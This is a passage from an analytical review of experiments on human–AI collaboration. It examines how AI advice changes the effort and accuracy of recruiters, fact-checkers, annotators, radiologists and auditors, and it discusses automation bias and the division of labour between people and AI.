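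The robot made no mistakes until the last block, and nobody told the students how reliable it was. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua did tell participants how accurate their AI was. He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and judged whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each applicant had done on a mathematics test. Recruiters had to click buttons to reveal the parts of an application, so he could record clicks as well as time.

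He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 more without feedback. The table shows the results for those 32 and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's own accuracy | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
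| About 85% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Better AI reduced effort only in comparison with worse AI. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than recruiters with the 75 per cent AI, but only 1.4 seconds less than recruiters with no AI, a difference well within the range of chance. The main question is why the weaker AI led recruiters to spend about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI.

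Every group made about eight or nine clicks, so the recruiters did not use those seconds to read more of each application. They may have thought harder about what they had read, or puzzled over recommendations they didn't trust. The weaker AI's effect also shrank, from about 12 extra seconds per application in the first half of the main task to 8 in the second.

These times resemble the hurried inspector's effort in the economic example, which jumps when she gets a mediocre AI and declines as the AI improves. They fit Dell'Acqua's own model less well, because in that model a person with an uninformative AI always does the work herself, so the recruiters without AI should have worked hardest.

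The experiment is better known for a different finding, that recruiters with the weaker AI made better decisions. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard Business School's HBS AI Institute, overstates the results by calling them "clear and striking". On whether to interview an applicant, the gap was one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. The gap was larger on a ten-point score that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision, but the p-value was still 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls.

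The economist Jason Collins argues in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) that recruiters should be taken out of simple prediction tasks like this one, not kept more alert. He points out that the stronger AI would have been right about 85 per cent of the time on its own, while the recruiters who used it were right only about 74 per cent of the time. They must have overruled many more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50 per cent longer on each application than recruiters with no AI, and were about as accurate as that AI alone.

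Collins is surely right about this task, because the applications contained little that the AI could not use and the recruiters could not telephone anyone or look anything up. His argument is weaker where people can find information that the AI lacks. It also does not imply that effort is useless. Recruiters could have spent less time and followed the better AI, or spent more time and learned which of its recommendations to reject, and the experiment shows only that they managed neither.

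He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more hopeful about the time results. Dell'Acqua's instructions described the stronger AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one "well", and used different words for how often each made mistakes, so nobody can tell whether the recruiters responded to those words or to the accuracy figures.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports that recruiters followed the weaker AI's advice in 53 per cent of cases, but this is poor evidence that they learned to spot its mistakes. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and the recruiters who used it were right 75.4 per cent of the time. If following the advice means making the same decision as the AI, the recruiters must have caught about 24 of every 25 of its errors. That is implausible for people who were right only 72 per cent of the time on their own, so the figure may measure something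 other than simple agreement.

### Fact-checking with an AI's probability on the screen

Unlike the recruiters, fact-checkers can look for more evidence. In an online experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (latest version August 2026), participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. About two-thirds were true. The researchers paid 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with accuracy. Each statement came with a link to a Google search, and participants could use any other source.

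The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024, and it had no internet access. The researchers converted its output into a calibrated probability, so about 80 per cent of the statements rated 80 per cent likely to be true were true. They recorded how long participants spent on each statement, whether they clicked the search link, and whether they said they had used an outside source.

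In the main comparison, 2,000 people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. They spent 44.6 seconds on a statement when the AI's probability was on the screen, compared with 48.3 seconds without it. They clicked the search link for about 37 per cent of statements rather than about 42 per cent, and reported using an outside source for about 63 per cent rather than about 69 per cent. Effort fell by 8 to 11 per cent, depending on the measure, while accuracy rose from 68.9 to 72.3 per cent.

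This is the clearest case so far of participants putting in less effort and giving better answers. It also agrees with the theorem that advice cannot lower average decision quality when there are only two possible states, though the theorem applies to perfect reasoners, which the participants were not.

People were mostly sensible about where they cut their effort. They saved about seven seconds on statements that the AI rated more than 75 per cent likely to be true, about four seconds on those it rated less than 25 per cent likely, and only one second on the uncertain statements in between.

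Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much this crowd-out damaged the information that people gathered for themselves. They compared how often a person's own evidence would have led to the right answer without the AI's probability. Across all statements the loss was about 0.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. On statements that the AI rated probably false, it was 2.7 points. These estimates depend on the assumption that time, clicks and reported sources capture all the relevant changes in effort. That assumption may not hold, because the circuit-board students seem to have paid less attention without any change in the time they took or the area they searched.

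### Why leaving the confident cases to the AI worked better

Participants improved on the AI's answers when its estimate was uncertain but made them worse when it was fairly certain, so accuracy would have been higher still if the AI alone had judged some of the statements. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 24 per cent, always answering "false" would have been right 76 per cent of the time. Participants who saw that number and could search the web were right about 73 per cent of the time. When the AI put the chance at 57 per cent, always answering "true" would have been right 57 per cent of the time, and participants were right about 64 per cent of the time.

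The researchers estimated people's accuracy at every level of the AI's probability and found that people were more accurate than the AI only when that probability was between 33 and 69 per cent. The best arrangement therefore let the AI decide everything outside that range and sent the rest to people, along with the AI's probability. The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives, counting statements that the AI decided alone as taking no human time.

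| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People decide everything and see one of only three probabilities | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without seeing its probability for each | 74.7% | 16.0 |
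| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20.0 |

Compared with showing people every statement, automating the cases where the AI was confident cut human time by more than half and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Just under half of the statements still went to people, which works out to roughly 44 seconds for each one, so the time saving did not come from hurrying.

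Participants got cases wrong when the AI was confident mainly because they trusted their own findings too much. Suppose the AI's probability amounts to odds of four to one that a statement is true, and a participant's search turns up evidence worth three to one that it is false. If the two are independent, the combined odds are four to three in favour of true, and she should answer "true". If she treats her own evidence as worth six to one, she will answer "false" and be wrong more often than not. Participants often made this kind of mistake. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

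Agarwal and colleagues calculated that correcting participants' overconfidence in their own findings would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting any undue distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. So more effort would not necessarily have solved the problem, because participants who overrate what they find may make more mistakes if they keep looking until they find something.

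The results also give little support for making an AI's assessment vaguer to keep people working. Reducing the assessment to three possible probabilities had no detectable effect on effort or accuracy. Hiding it restored some effort, but accuracy fell by more than three percentage points when people had to decide every case. The loss almost disappeared when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, because its probabilities for the remaining cases contained very little useful information.

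### What a 2026 model changes

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, let it search the web, and ran it on 5,000 of the statements. They used the accuracy of the 2024 participants at each level of probability to predict how well people would do with the model's assessments, rather than recruiting new participants.

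Sol alone was right on 86.4 per cent of the statements. If people saw Sol's probability and made every decision, the predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent. Under the best division of labour, people would still receive 13.9 per cent of the statements, compared with 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o as the AI. But accuracy would be only about 0.4 percentage points higher than if Sol decided everything, because most of the statements left for people lay near the edge of the range where they do better than the AI.

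Even that small gain may be too optimistic, because the prediction assumes that people are as useful on statements Sol rates 50 per cent likely as on those GPT-4o rated 50 per cent likely. GPT-4o had no internet access, so its ratings were often uncertain for facts that a person could find with a quick search. Sol had already searched, so where its rating is still uncertain, a participant with a Google link and less than a minute to spare would probably not do much better.

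Sol's score also understates its accuracy. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. If those 20 are typical, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5 or 6 per cent than to 14, and people have fewer mistakes to catch.

This exercise did not measure effort, but the 2024 participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement that the AI rated certain to be true than on one it rated 50 per cent likely. Sol gives far fewer middling ratings, so people who saw its assessments would probably check less than people did with GPT-4o. That would hardly matter on this task, but it would matter in work where the AI's rare errors have serious consequences and a person could still find them.

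### Annotators who correct AI labels

Data annotation, in which people attach labels to documents or images, is closer to the daily work of content moderators. Increasingly, an AI system proposes each label and the annotator accepts or corrects it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which 2,784 online annotators checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. On each of ten screens, annotators saw a table and a figure supposedly from an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

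Every annotator saw the supposed AI figures, so the experiment cannot show whether these made people put in more or less effort than they would have alone. It does show that time spent is a poor indicator of how well people check. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and they averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong.

How many errors annotators caught depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31 per cent of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. Annotators who don't understand a rule won't find a breach of it by studying the table for longer.

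After controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, Beck and colleagues found that slower annotators were more accurate overall and accepted fewer wrong figures. These annotators also rejected more correct figures, perhaps because people who keep looking for a mistake eventually think they have found one.

The researchers randomly varied three features of the task. One was whether annotators had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, which made rejecting more work than accepting. The half who had to do this rejected fewer correct figures as well as fewer wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower. Beck and colleagues interpret the drop in rejections as reduced engagement, but less careful checking would probably have made these annotators worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. They seem instead to have wanted stronger evidence before rejecting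 a figure.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no clear difference, but it was only 75 pence and most people had little chance of winning it. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This is surprising because the chemical inspectors checked less as they saw how reliable their partner was. But three figures gave annotators little evidence of the AI's reliability, and those who missed the early errors would have had no reason to distrust it.

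Annotators' existing attitudes to AI were a better predictor of how they performed. In a survey a week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of its errors and were less accurate. This is consistent with complacency, although the survey cannot prove that the attitudes caused the mistakes.

These results also show why agreement between annotators is a poor measure of how carefully they check. Employers often judge annotation by how often two annotators give the same label, but two annotators who accept the same wrong AI suggestion without looking will also agree. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when both annotators have seen the same suggestion.

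### Second opinions on removing posts

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had started using large language models to give a second opinion on some content before taking action against it. Meta presented this as a way to reduce mistaken removals. The announcement gave no figures on how long human moderators spend on a case or how carefully they look, so it does not show whether the second opinions changed their effort.

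When a moderator decides first, her judgement is independent, unlike the annotators'. She might take less care over removals because the AI will stop the worst mistakes, or more care if her manager sees how often the AI disagrees with her.

An AI second opinion may also change which mistakes a moderator makes. If the AI reviews only the posts she wants to remove, nobody checks her decision to leave a harmful post up. She could then avoid disagreements by removing fewer posts. Her rate of agreement with the AI would rise and the company would count fewer mistaken removals, even if she had stopped reading the posts properly. To detect this, the company would have to add harmful posts to her queue and count how many she left up.

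## Controlled studies of radiologists

Radiologists train for years, unlike most of the people who inspected circuit boards or checked facts, who had no special training. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Two of these researchers also ran the fact-checking experiment.

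For each patient, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's history, or all three. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 system called CheXpert trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, gave a probability for each of 14 conditions without using the history. Radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up, while the software recorded their clicks and time spent.

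Most of the radiologists read 15 patients under each of the four arrangements, in random order. A group of 33 in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under every arrangement, waiting at least two weeks before rereading a patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists. Their main results cover two broad types of abnormality, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

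The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history made them slightly more accurate, bringing their probabilities about 4 per cent closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the AI's predictions closed about 18 per cent of the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it.

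Radiologists' effort hardly changed when they had the AI's help. They spent 154 seconds on a patient when they had only the X-ray, and about six seconds more when they also saw the AI's predictions. Even that increase is doubtful, because when the researchers compared only the first condition each radiologist worked under, which rules out any carry-over from earlier ones, those with the AI were about six seconds faster. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in either direction. As far as time and clicks can measure effort, the AI's failure to help therefore doesn't seem to be due to radiologists trying less.

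The researchers also offered some randomly chosen radiologists a chance to win $120 for accuracy. The incentive had no clear effect on accuracy, time or clicks. The radiologists may already have been working about as hard as they do in their jobs. On the two main findings, they disagreed with the specialists 19.4 per cent of the time, the same rate as the hospital radiologists who originally read these X-rays.

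### Counting the same evidence twice

Seeing the AI's prediction did not change radiologists' average accuracy, because gains and losses cancelled out. It raised accuracy when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely, but lowered it when the AI's prediction was uncertain or when the radiologists were already confident that the condition was absent.

Extra information can't make a perfect reasoner less accurate on a yes-or-no question, so the radiologists must have been combining the two opinions badly. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how they did it:

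log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

"AI evidence" is how much the AI's prediction would multiply the odds if it were separate evidence. Someone combining two separate opinions should give both terms a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should quadruple the odds multiplies them by only about 1.4.

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but this alone does no harm, because she still adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. The harm comes from treating the AI's opinion as independent of her own when both are based on the same X-ray.

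For example, suppose that 15 per cent of patients have a cloudy area in the lungs. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50 per cent. The AI then puts it at 30 per cent. If she treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own, she counts it as evidence for disease because it is twice the usual rate. With the weights above, her estimate rises to about 56 per cent. But the AI has probably responded to the same shadow. If it still gives only 30 per cent, the shadow is probably less worrying than she thought, and she should lower her estimate.

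The researchers calculated that this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of cases, and seeing the AI's prediction did make them less accurate in those cases. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more would not fix this, because it would make their wrong adjustments larger as well as their right ones.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for 15 findings. Average accuracy on these was 90.1 per cent without the AI and 90.6 per cent with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched how often they were right gained more from the AI. This fits the fact-checking results, in which people did worse because they overrated their own evidence. But it is a correlation, so training radiologists to judge their own accuracy might not produce the same gain.

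Agarwal and colleagues also found that the best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would handle only about half of the cases when looking for cloudy areas in the lungs. A newer AI would presumably take a larger share, but the overlap would remain because the AI and the radiologist would still be reading the same image.

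### When the first reader is an AI

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how radiologists treat an AI and a colleague, which the chest X-ray experiment could not do because it had no human partners. The study used mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system marked suspicious areas as first readers. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases as second readers and made the final decisions. They could see the first reader's marks and accept, dismiss or add to them, so their judgements were not independent. One author, Mickaël Tardy, works for Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

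For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose which cases had an AI first reader and which a human one. They also randomly chose whether to reveal this. All marks appeared as plain boxes so that second readers could not recognise the AI's by their shape.

| | Breasts with cancer identified | Healthy breasts cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first read | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
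| Radiologists' first reads | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Final decision after an AI first read | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Final decision after a human first read | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The abstract gives 80.8 per cent as the AI's accuracy, but the results section shows that this is the accuracy of the final decisions. Those decisions were less accurate after an AI first read than after a human one, mainly because the AI raised many false alarms and the second readers removed only some of them. The researchers estimate that in a normal screening population, 208 of every 1,000 women would be recalled after an AI first read, compared with 168 after a human first read.

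The second readers did, however, correct the AI more effectively than they corrected their colleagues. Among first reads that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the first reader was the AI. An increase in odds of that size would raise a 20 per cent chance of a correct decision to about 35 per cent.

This may be because second readers put in more effort or because the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. The researchers did not record reading times. Second readers rejected 63 per cent of the AI's false alarms about coarse calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21 per cent of those about benign masses. Some of the AI's boxes contained only normal tissue. If human first readers rarely made such obvious mistakes, second readers could have corrected the AI more often without looking harder.

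The radiologists also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a human had marked. Those 13 dismissals are enough to explain why they missed more cancers after an AI first read. Prejudice against the AI can't fully explain the dismissals, because in six of the 13 cases the radiologists did not know whether the AI or a human had made the mark. The tumours were mostly small or faint, and the AI's many false alarms may have made its correct marks easier to dismiss.

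Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a human led them to correct errors more often, in 19.1 per cent of cases instead of 13.6 per cent. Each group had about 440 cases, so this amounts to roughly 84 corrections instead of 60. The figures combine AI and human first reads, so they don't show that people check an AI's work more carefully when they know it comes from an AI. Knowing the source may have helped second readers guess what kinds of mistake to look for.

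### Why reading times point both ways

Studies that timed radiologists differ on whether AI makes them faster or slower. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), Swedish radiologists took an average of 21 seconds to read a mammogram without AI and 13 seconds with it. Pacilè and colleagues (2020) reported an increase from 63 seconds without AI to 72 with it.

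The Swedish times are short partly because of how the radiologists measured them. They started a stopwatch when the images appeared and stopped it when they decided whether to flag the case, before describing what they had found. They also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and saw all four images at once.

The point at which timing stops could also affect whether reading time appears to rise or fall. An AI's marks might help a radiologist decide sooner whether a case looks suspicious, but then give her more areas to examine and describe. If timing stopped at the decision, it would record only the time saved. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues knew of no difference in method that would explain the opposite results, and speculated that how and when the software displayed its findings might matter.

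Practice is another likely explanation for some or all of the eight seconds saved in Sweden. The Swedish radiologists read all 758 mammograms without AI, then read them again with AI six weeks later. In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists in Vietnam spent about 80 seconds less on each patient in their fourth session than in their first, a far larger change than the AI produced.

A small Japanese study tested the two conditions in the opposite order and found the opposite result. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes supposedly drawn by an AI, then again without boxes at least two weeks later. On the images with correctly marked tumours, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes. Practice would again make the second session faster, which this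 time favours working without AI.

The effect also depends on the task. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, a study of 18 radiologists reading three-dimensional mammograms, AI cut the average reading time from 41 seconds to 36 while accuracy rose. These scans consist of many image slices, so an AI mark may save a lot of scrolling. The chest X-ray experiment is the best guide to the effect of AI itself because it mostly randomised the order, and it found a small change.

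### Where radiologists look after an AI cue

AI can change how radiologists search an image without changing how long they take. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Reading time was about 30 seconds with or without AI. With AI, the radiologists spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancer, compared with 4.4 without it, and the share of the breast they looked at closely fell from 11.1 to 9.5 per cent. They were also better at telling cancers from healthy breasts when they used AI.

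The radiologists in the Japanese study also looked longer at the tumours, but they searched more of the lungs when they had the boxes. That result is weaker evidence because only three radiologists took part and they always read the images with the boxes first. The researchers also left out the images with wrong or missing boxes.

A narrower search is efficient when the AI has marked the right place, but it can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer the AI has not marked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

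On the cancers that the AI had missed, the radiologists also fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points a second (0.44, down from 0.47). This 6 per cent fall seems too small to explain such a large drop in detection. They may have looked at the tumours and judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them.

The readers also seem to have become more reluctant to recall anyone. Among healthy women whom the AI wrongly marked, they cleared 39 per cent with AI and only 21 per cent without it. If they had obeyed the marks, they would have cleared fewer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks with scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they worked without AI, but only two did after seeing those scores. The low scores may have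 reassured them more than the marks alarmed them.

The Swedish study used the same company's AI and found a similar shift. After two readings and a discussion of flagged cases, the radiologists detected 81 per cent of cancers without AI and 75 per cent with it, while the share of healthy women they cleared rose from 67 to 86 per cent. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had previously detected and detected 16 they had previously missed. Some of those changes would probably have happened if they had reread the cases without AI.

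### How large is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on it by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

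| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because the right suggestions presumably raised the other scores. A fairer comparison would use the radiologists' accuracy without any suggestion. A 2026 study in Milan measured how often radiologists changed their decisions. They followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

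The radiologists who read chest X-rays gave the AI too little weight, while those who read mammograms made errors by following it. These findings are compatible, because someone who gives an AI too little weight overall can still follow it when it is wrong, especially if her own opinion is weak. Studies of automation bias also concentrate on cases where the AI is wrong, in which any influence it has does harm, while the chest X-ray experiment averaged over all cases.

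The effect on a clinic depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose again that 1,000 women include six with cancer and that the AI marks five of them. If a radiologist's chance of detecting the sixth falls from 71 to 39 per cent, the clinic misses about one extra cancer for every 3,000 women. It would still detect more cancers overall if the marks raised her chance of detecting each of the other five by more than 6.4 percentage points.

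### What laboratory reading leaves out

Researchers fill their test sets with cancers because a realistic set would need thousands of mammograms to include enough of them. About six in 1,000 women have cancer in routine screening, but 40 of the 60 cases in the British eye-tracking study were cancers. The AI was wrong in 28 of those 60 cases, far more often than any clinic would tolerate.

Radiologists behave differently when cancer is common. The hospital radiologists who originally screened the women in the Swedish study detected 61 per cent of the cancers and cleared 98 per cent of the healthy women. The study's own radiologists, reading the same mammograms without AI, detected 81 per cent of the cancers but cleared only 67 per cent of the healthy women, and no screening programme could recall the other third. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think their radiologists gradually realised how many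 of the women had cancer and became more willing to flag cases. But these radiologists were also different people from the original ones and had no earlier mammograms for comparison, so the mix of cases may not explain the whole gap.

It is hard to tell from laboratory studies how large the effect of AI would be in a clinic. Laboratory readers may soon learn that unmarked cancers are common, which would give them a reason to keep searching. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which accurate computer marks reduced this effect, but inaccurate ones caused people to miss more cancers.

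Nobody in these experiments could harm a patient or face a lawsuit. In practice, doctors who overrule an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Like embarrassment, that risk could either raise or lower a radiologist's effort. Gommers told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that radiologists who use AI need to feel accountable for their own decisions, but her experiment did not vary accountability.

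Readers in laboratory studies can also usually take their time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, sometimes under time pressure. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements for wrong AI advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Short experiments also can't show how habits develop. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the scans it flagged, but by the second year only 12 per cent. The rejection rate can't show whether they had learned when the AI was right or had stopped checking.

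## Studies of auditors

A financial audit already includes several second opinions. Junior staff test a company's records and write up the results in workpapers, a senior auditor or manager reviews the workpapers, and the partner in charge signs the audit opinion. On many audits, including those of listed companies, a second partner from outside the team reviews the main judgements before the firm issues the opinion. An AI tool that assesses the same accounts adds another check to a process in which each person knows that someone else has checked the accounts or will do so.

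Whether the AI's extra assessment helps depends on how the other checkers react to it. Suppose 1,000 errors enter the chain and three people in turn each catch 60 per cent of the errors that reach them, so 64 get through. Adding an AI that also catches 60 per cent would cut that to about 26, as long as it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the people. But if its presence led each person to catch only 45 per cent, about 67 errors would get through, slightly more than without the AI.

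### When the AI contradicts the client

Most experiments on auditors and AI measure reliance, meaning how far the auditor's decision moves towards the advice. This is different from how hard the auditor worked to reach the decision. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), the best known of these experiments, examines what auditors do when their own firm's evidence contradicts the client's figures.

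An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the design. The researchers gave 170 senior auditors from the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) a case about a bank's estimate of its future loan losses. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overvalued the property securing the loans and so overstated its earnings by $28 million. All the auditors saw the same evidence, but some read that it came from the firm's human specialists and the others that it came from the firm's AI system.

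The researchers also varied the bank's method. In one version the bank applied market data to every property in the same way, and in the other it relied on its loan officers' judgement. The table shows the average correction auditors proposed, in millions of dollars.

| How the bank valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |
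| Loan officers' judgement | 22.1 | 19.9 |

When the bank's method looked rigorous, auditors proposed $8.6 million less if the contrary evidence came from an AI. The gap in the second row is small enough that it could be due to chance. Uniformity was not a good reason to trust the bank, because its managers could still choose which market data to use.

The pattern is somewhat fragile. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who later misremembered where the evidence came from or how the bank had valued the property. With those auditors included, the one-sided p-value for the effect of the bank's method on the AI's influence rises from 0.02 to 0.16. Only 4 per cent of the auditors had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors who now use it every week might respond differently.

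Commerford and colleagues did not measure effort. An auditor who proposed a correction of $11 million may have thought hard about the AI's evidence and rejected it, or only skimmed it. She also had no earlier answer of her own for the AI to contradict, as a radiologist does when software disputes her reading. Her job was to settle a disagreement between the AI and the client.

Later experiments have tested what makes auditors accept an AI's advice. Gies Business' *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025) describes one in which Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla asked experienced auditors to evaluate a client's valuation of a patent. The auditors relied more on an algorithm that learned from new data than on a fixed one, mainly when the patent's value was very uncertain. People with business degrees, standing in for company managers, responded the same way.

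*Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) reports two experiments by Mark Peecher and colleagues with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Just before an audit case, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. Those who wrote about their weakest skill gave much less weight to good advice that drew on AI. The researchers think that the pressure to learn AI makes experienced people feel inadequate, and that they protect themselves by dismissing its output.

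The case concerned a discount rate, the figure that converts future income into a present value. According to the researchers' account for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), most of the auditors ranked data analysis and IT among their weakest skills, and they had to assess the rate that the client's managers proposed. Dismissing the advice therefore meant accepting a more aggressive estimate from the client. Pride seems to have given the auditors a reason to ignore a warning, whereas in the economic models it gave people a reason to check. But these experiments, too, measured what auditors did with advice, not whether auditors with an AI put more or less effort into checking than auditors without one.

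### Following up a red flag

Auditors' requests for further work are a closer measure of effort. Li, Gold and colleagues gave 173 audit practitioners a case in which a data-analysis test showed that a company's sales were consistent with other evidence, except for one section that might indicate fraud. Some read that they had developed the test themselves, and others that they had inherited it from a colleague. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports that 54 per cent of the first group wanted more work done, compared with 26 per cent of the second.

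A third group inherited the test along with a memo explaining how the colleague had developed it, and 34 per cent of them wanted more work. NC State's press office called this substantially better than 26 per cent. But if the groups were about equal in size, the difference is only about five people, which on this count alone could easily be due to chance. The gap between people who developed a test and people who inherited one is much too large to be due to chance.

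The researchers attribute this gap to a sense of ownership. Their test was a data analysis, not an AI second opinion, but an auditor who uses her firm's AI has usually inherited it in the same sense. The experiment had no group without a test, so it can't show whether inheriting one is worse than having none. It also recorded only what people said they would do in a written case, without requiring them to spend time following up the red flag.

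In *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, Peters (2022) found that auditors were less sceptical of work by an automated tool than of the same work by a member of their team. Encouraging them to think of counterarguments reduced the difference. Peters had predicted that auditors would rely on the tool's output instead of looking for information themselves, which is how automation complacency would appear in an audit. He also tested whether this lack of vigilance carried over to their next task, and found no evidence that it did.

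This result may have the same explanation as the seemingly opposite one from Commerford and colleagues, whose auditors trusted the machine less than the human. The AI in that experiment was challenging the client, so an auditor who dismissed it could change the client's figure less. An auditor who accepts a tool's finished work without question also avoids an inquiry. Auditors may find it easier with a machine than with a colleague to take whichever view lets them finish the work, though neither experiment tested this.

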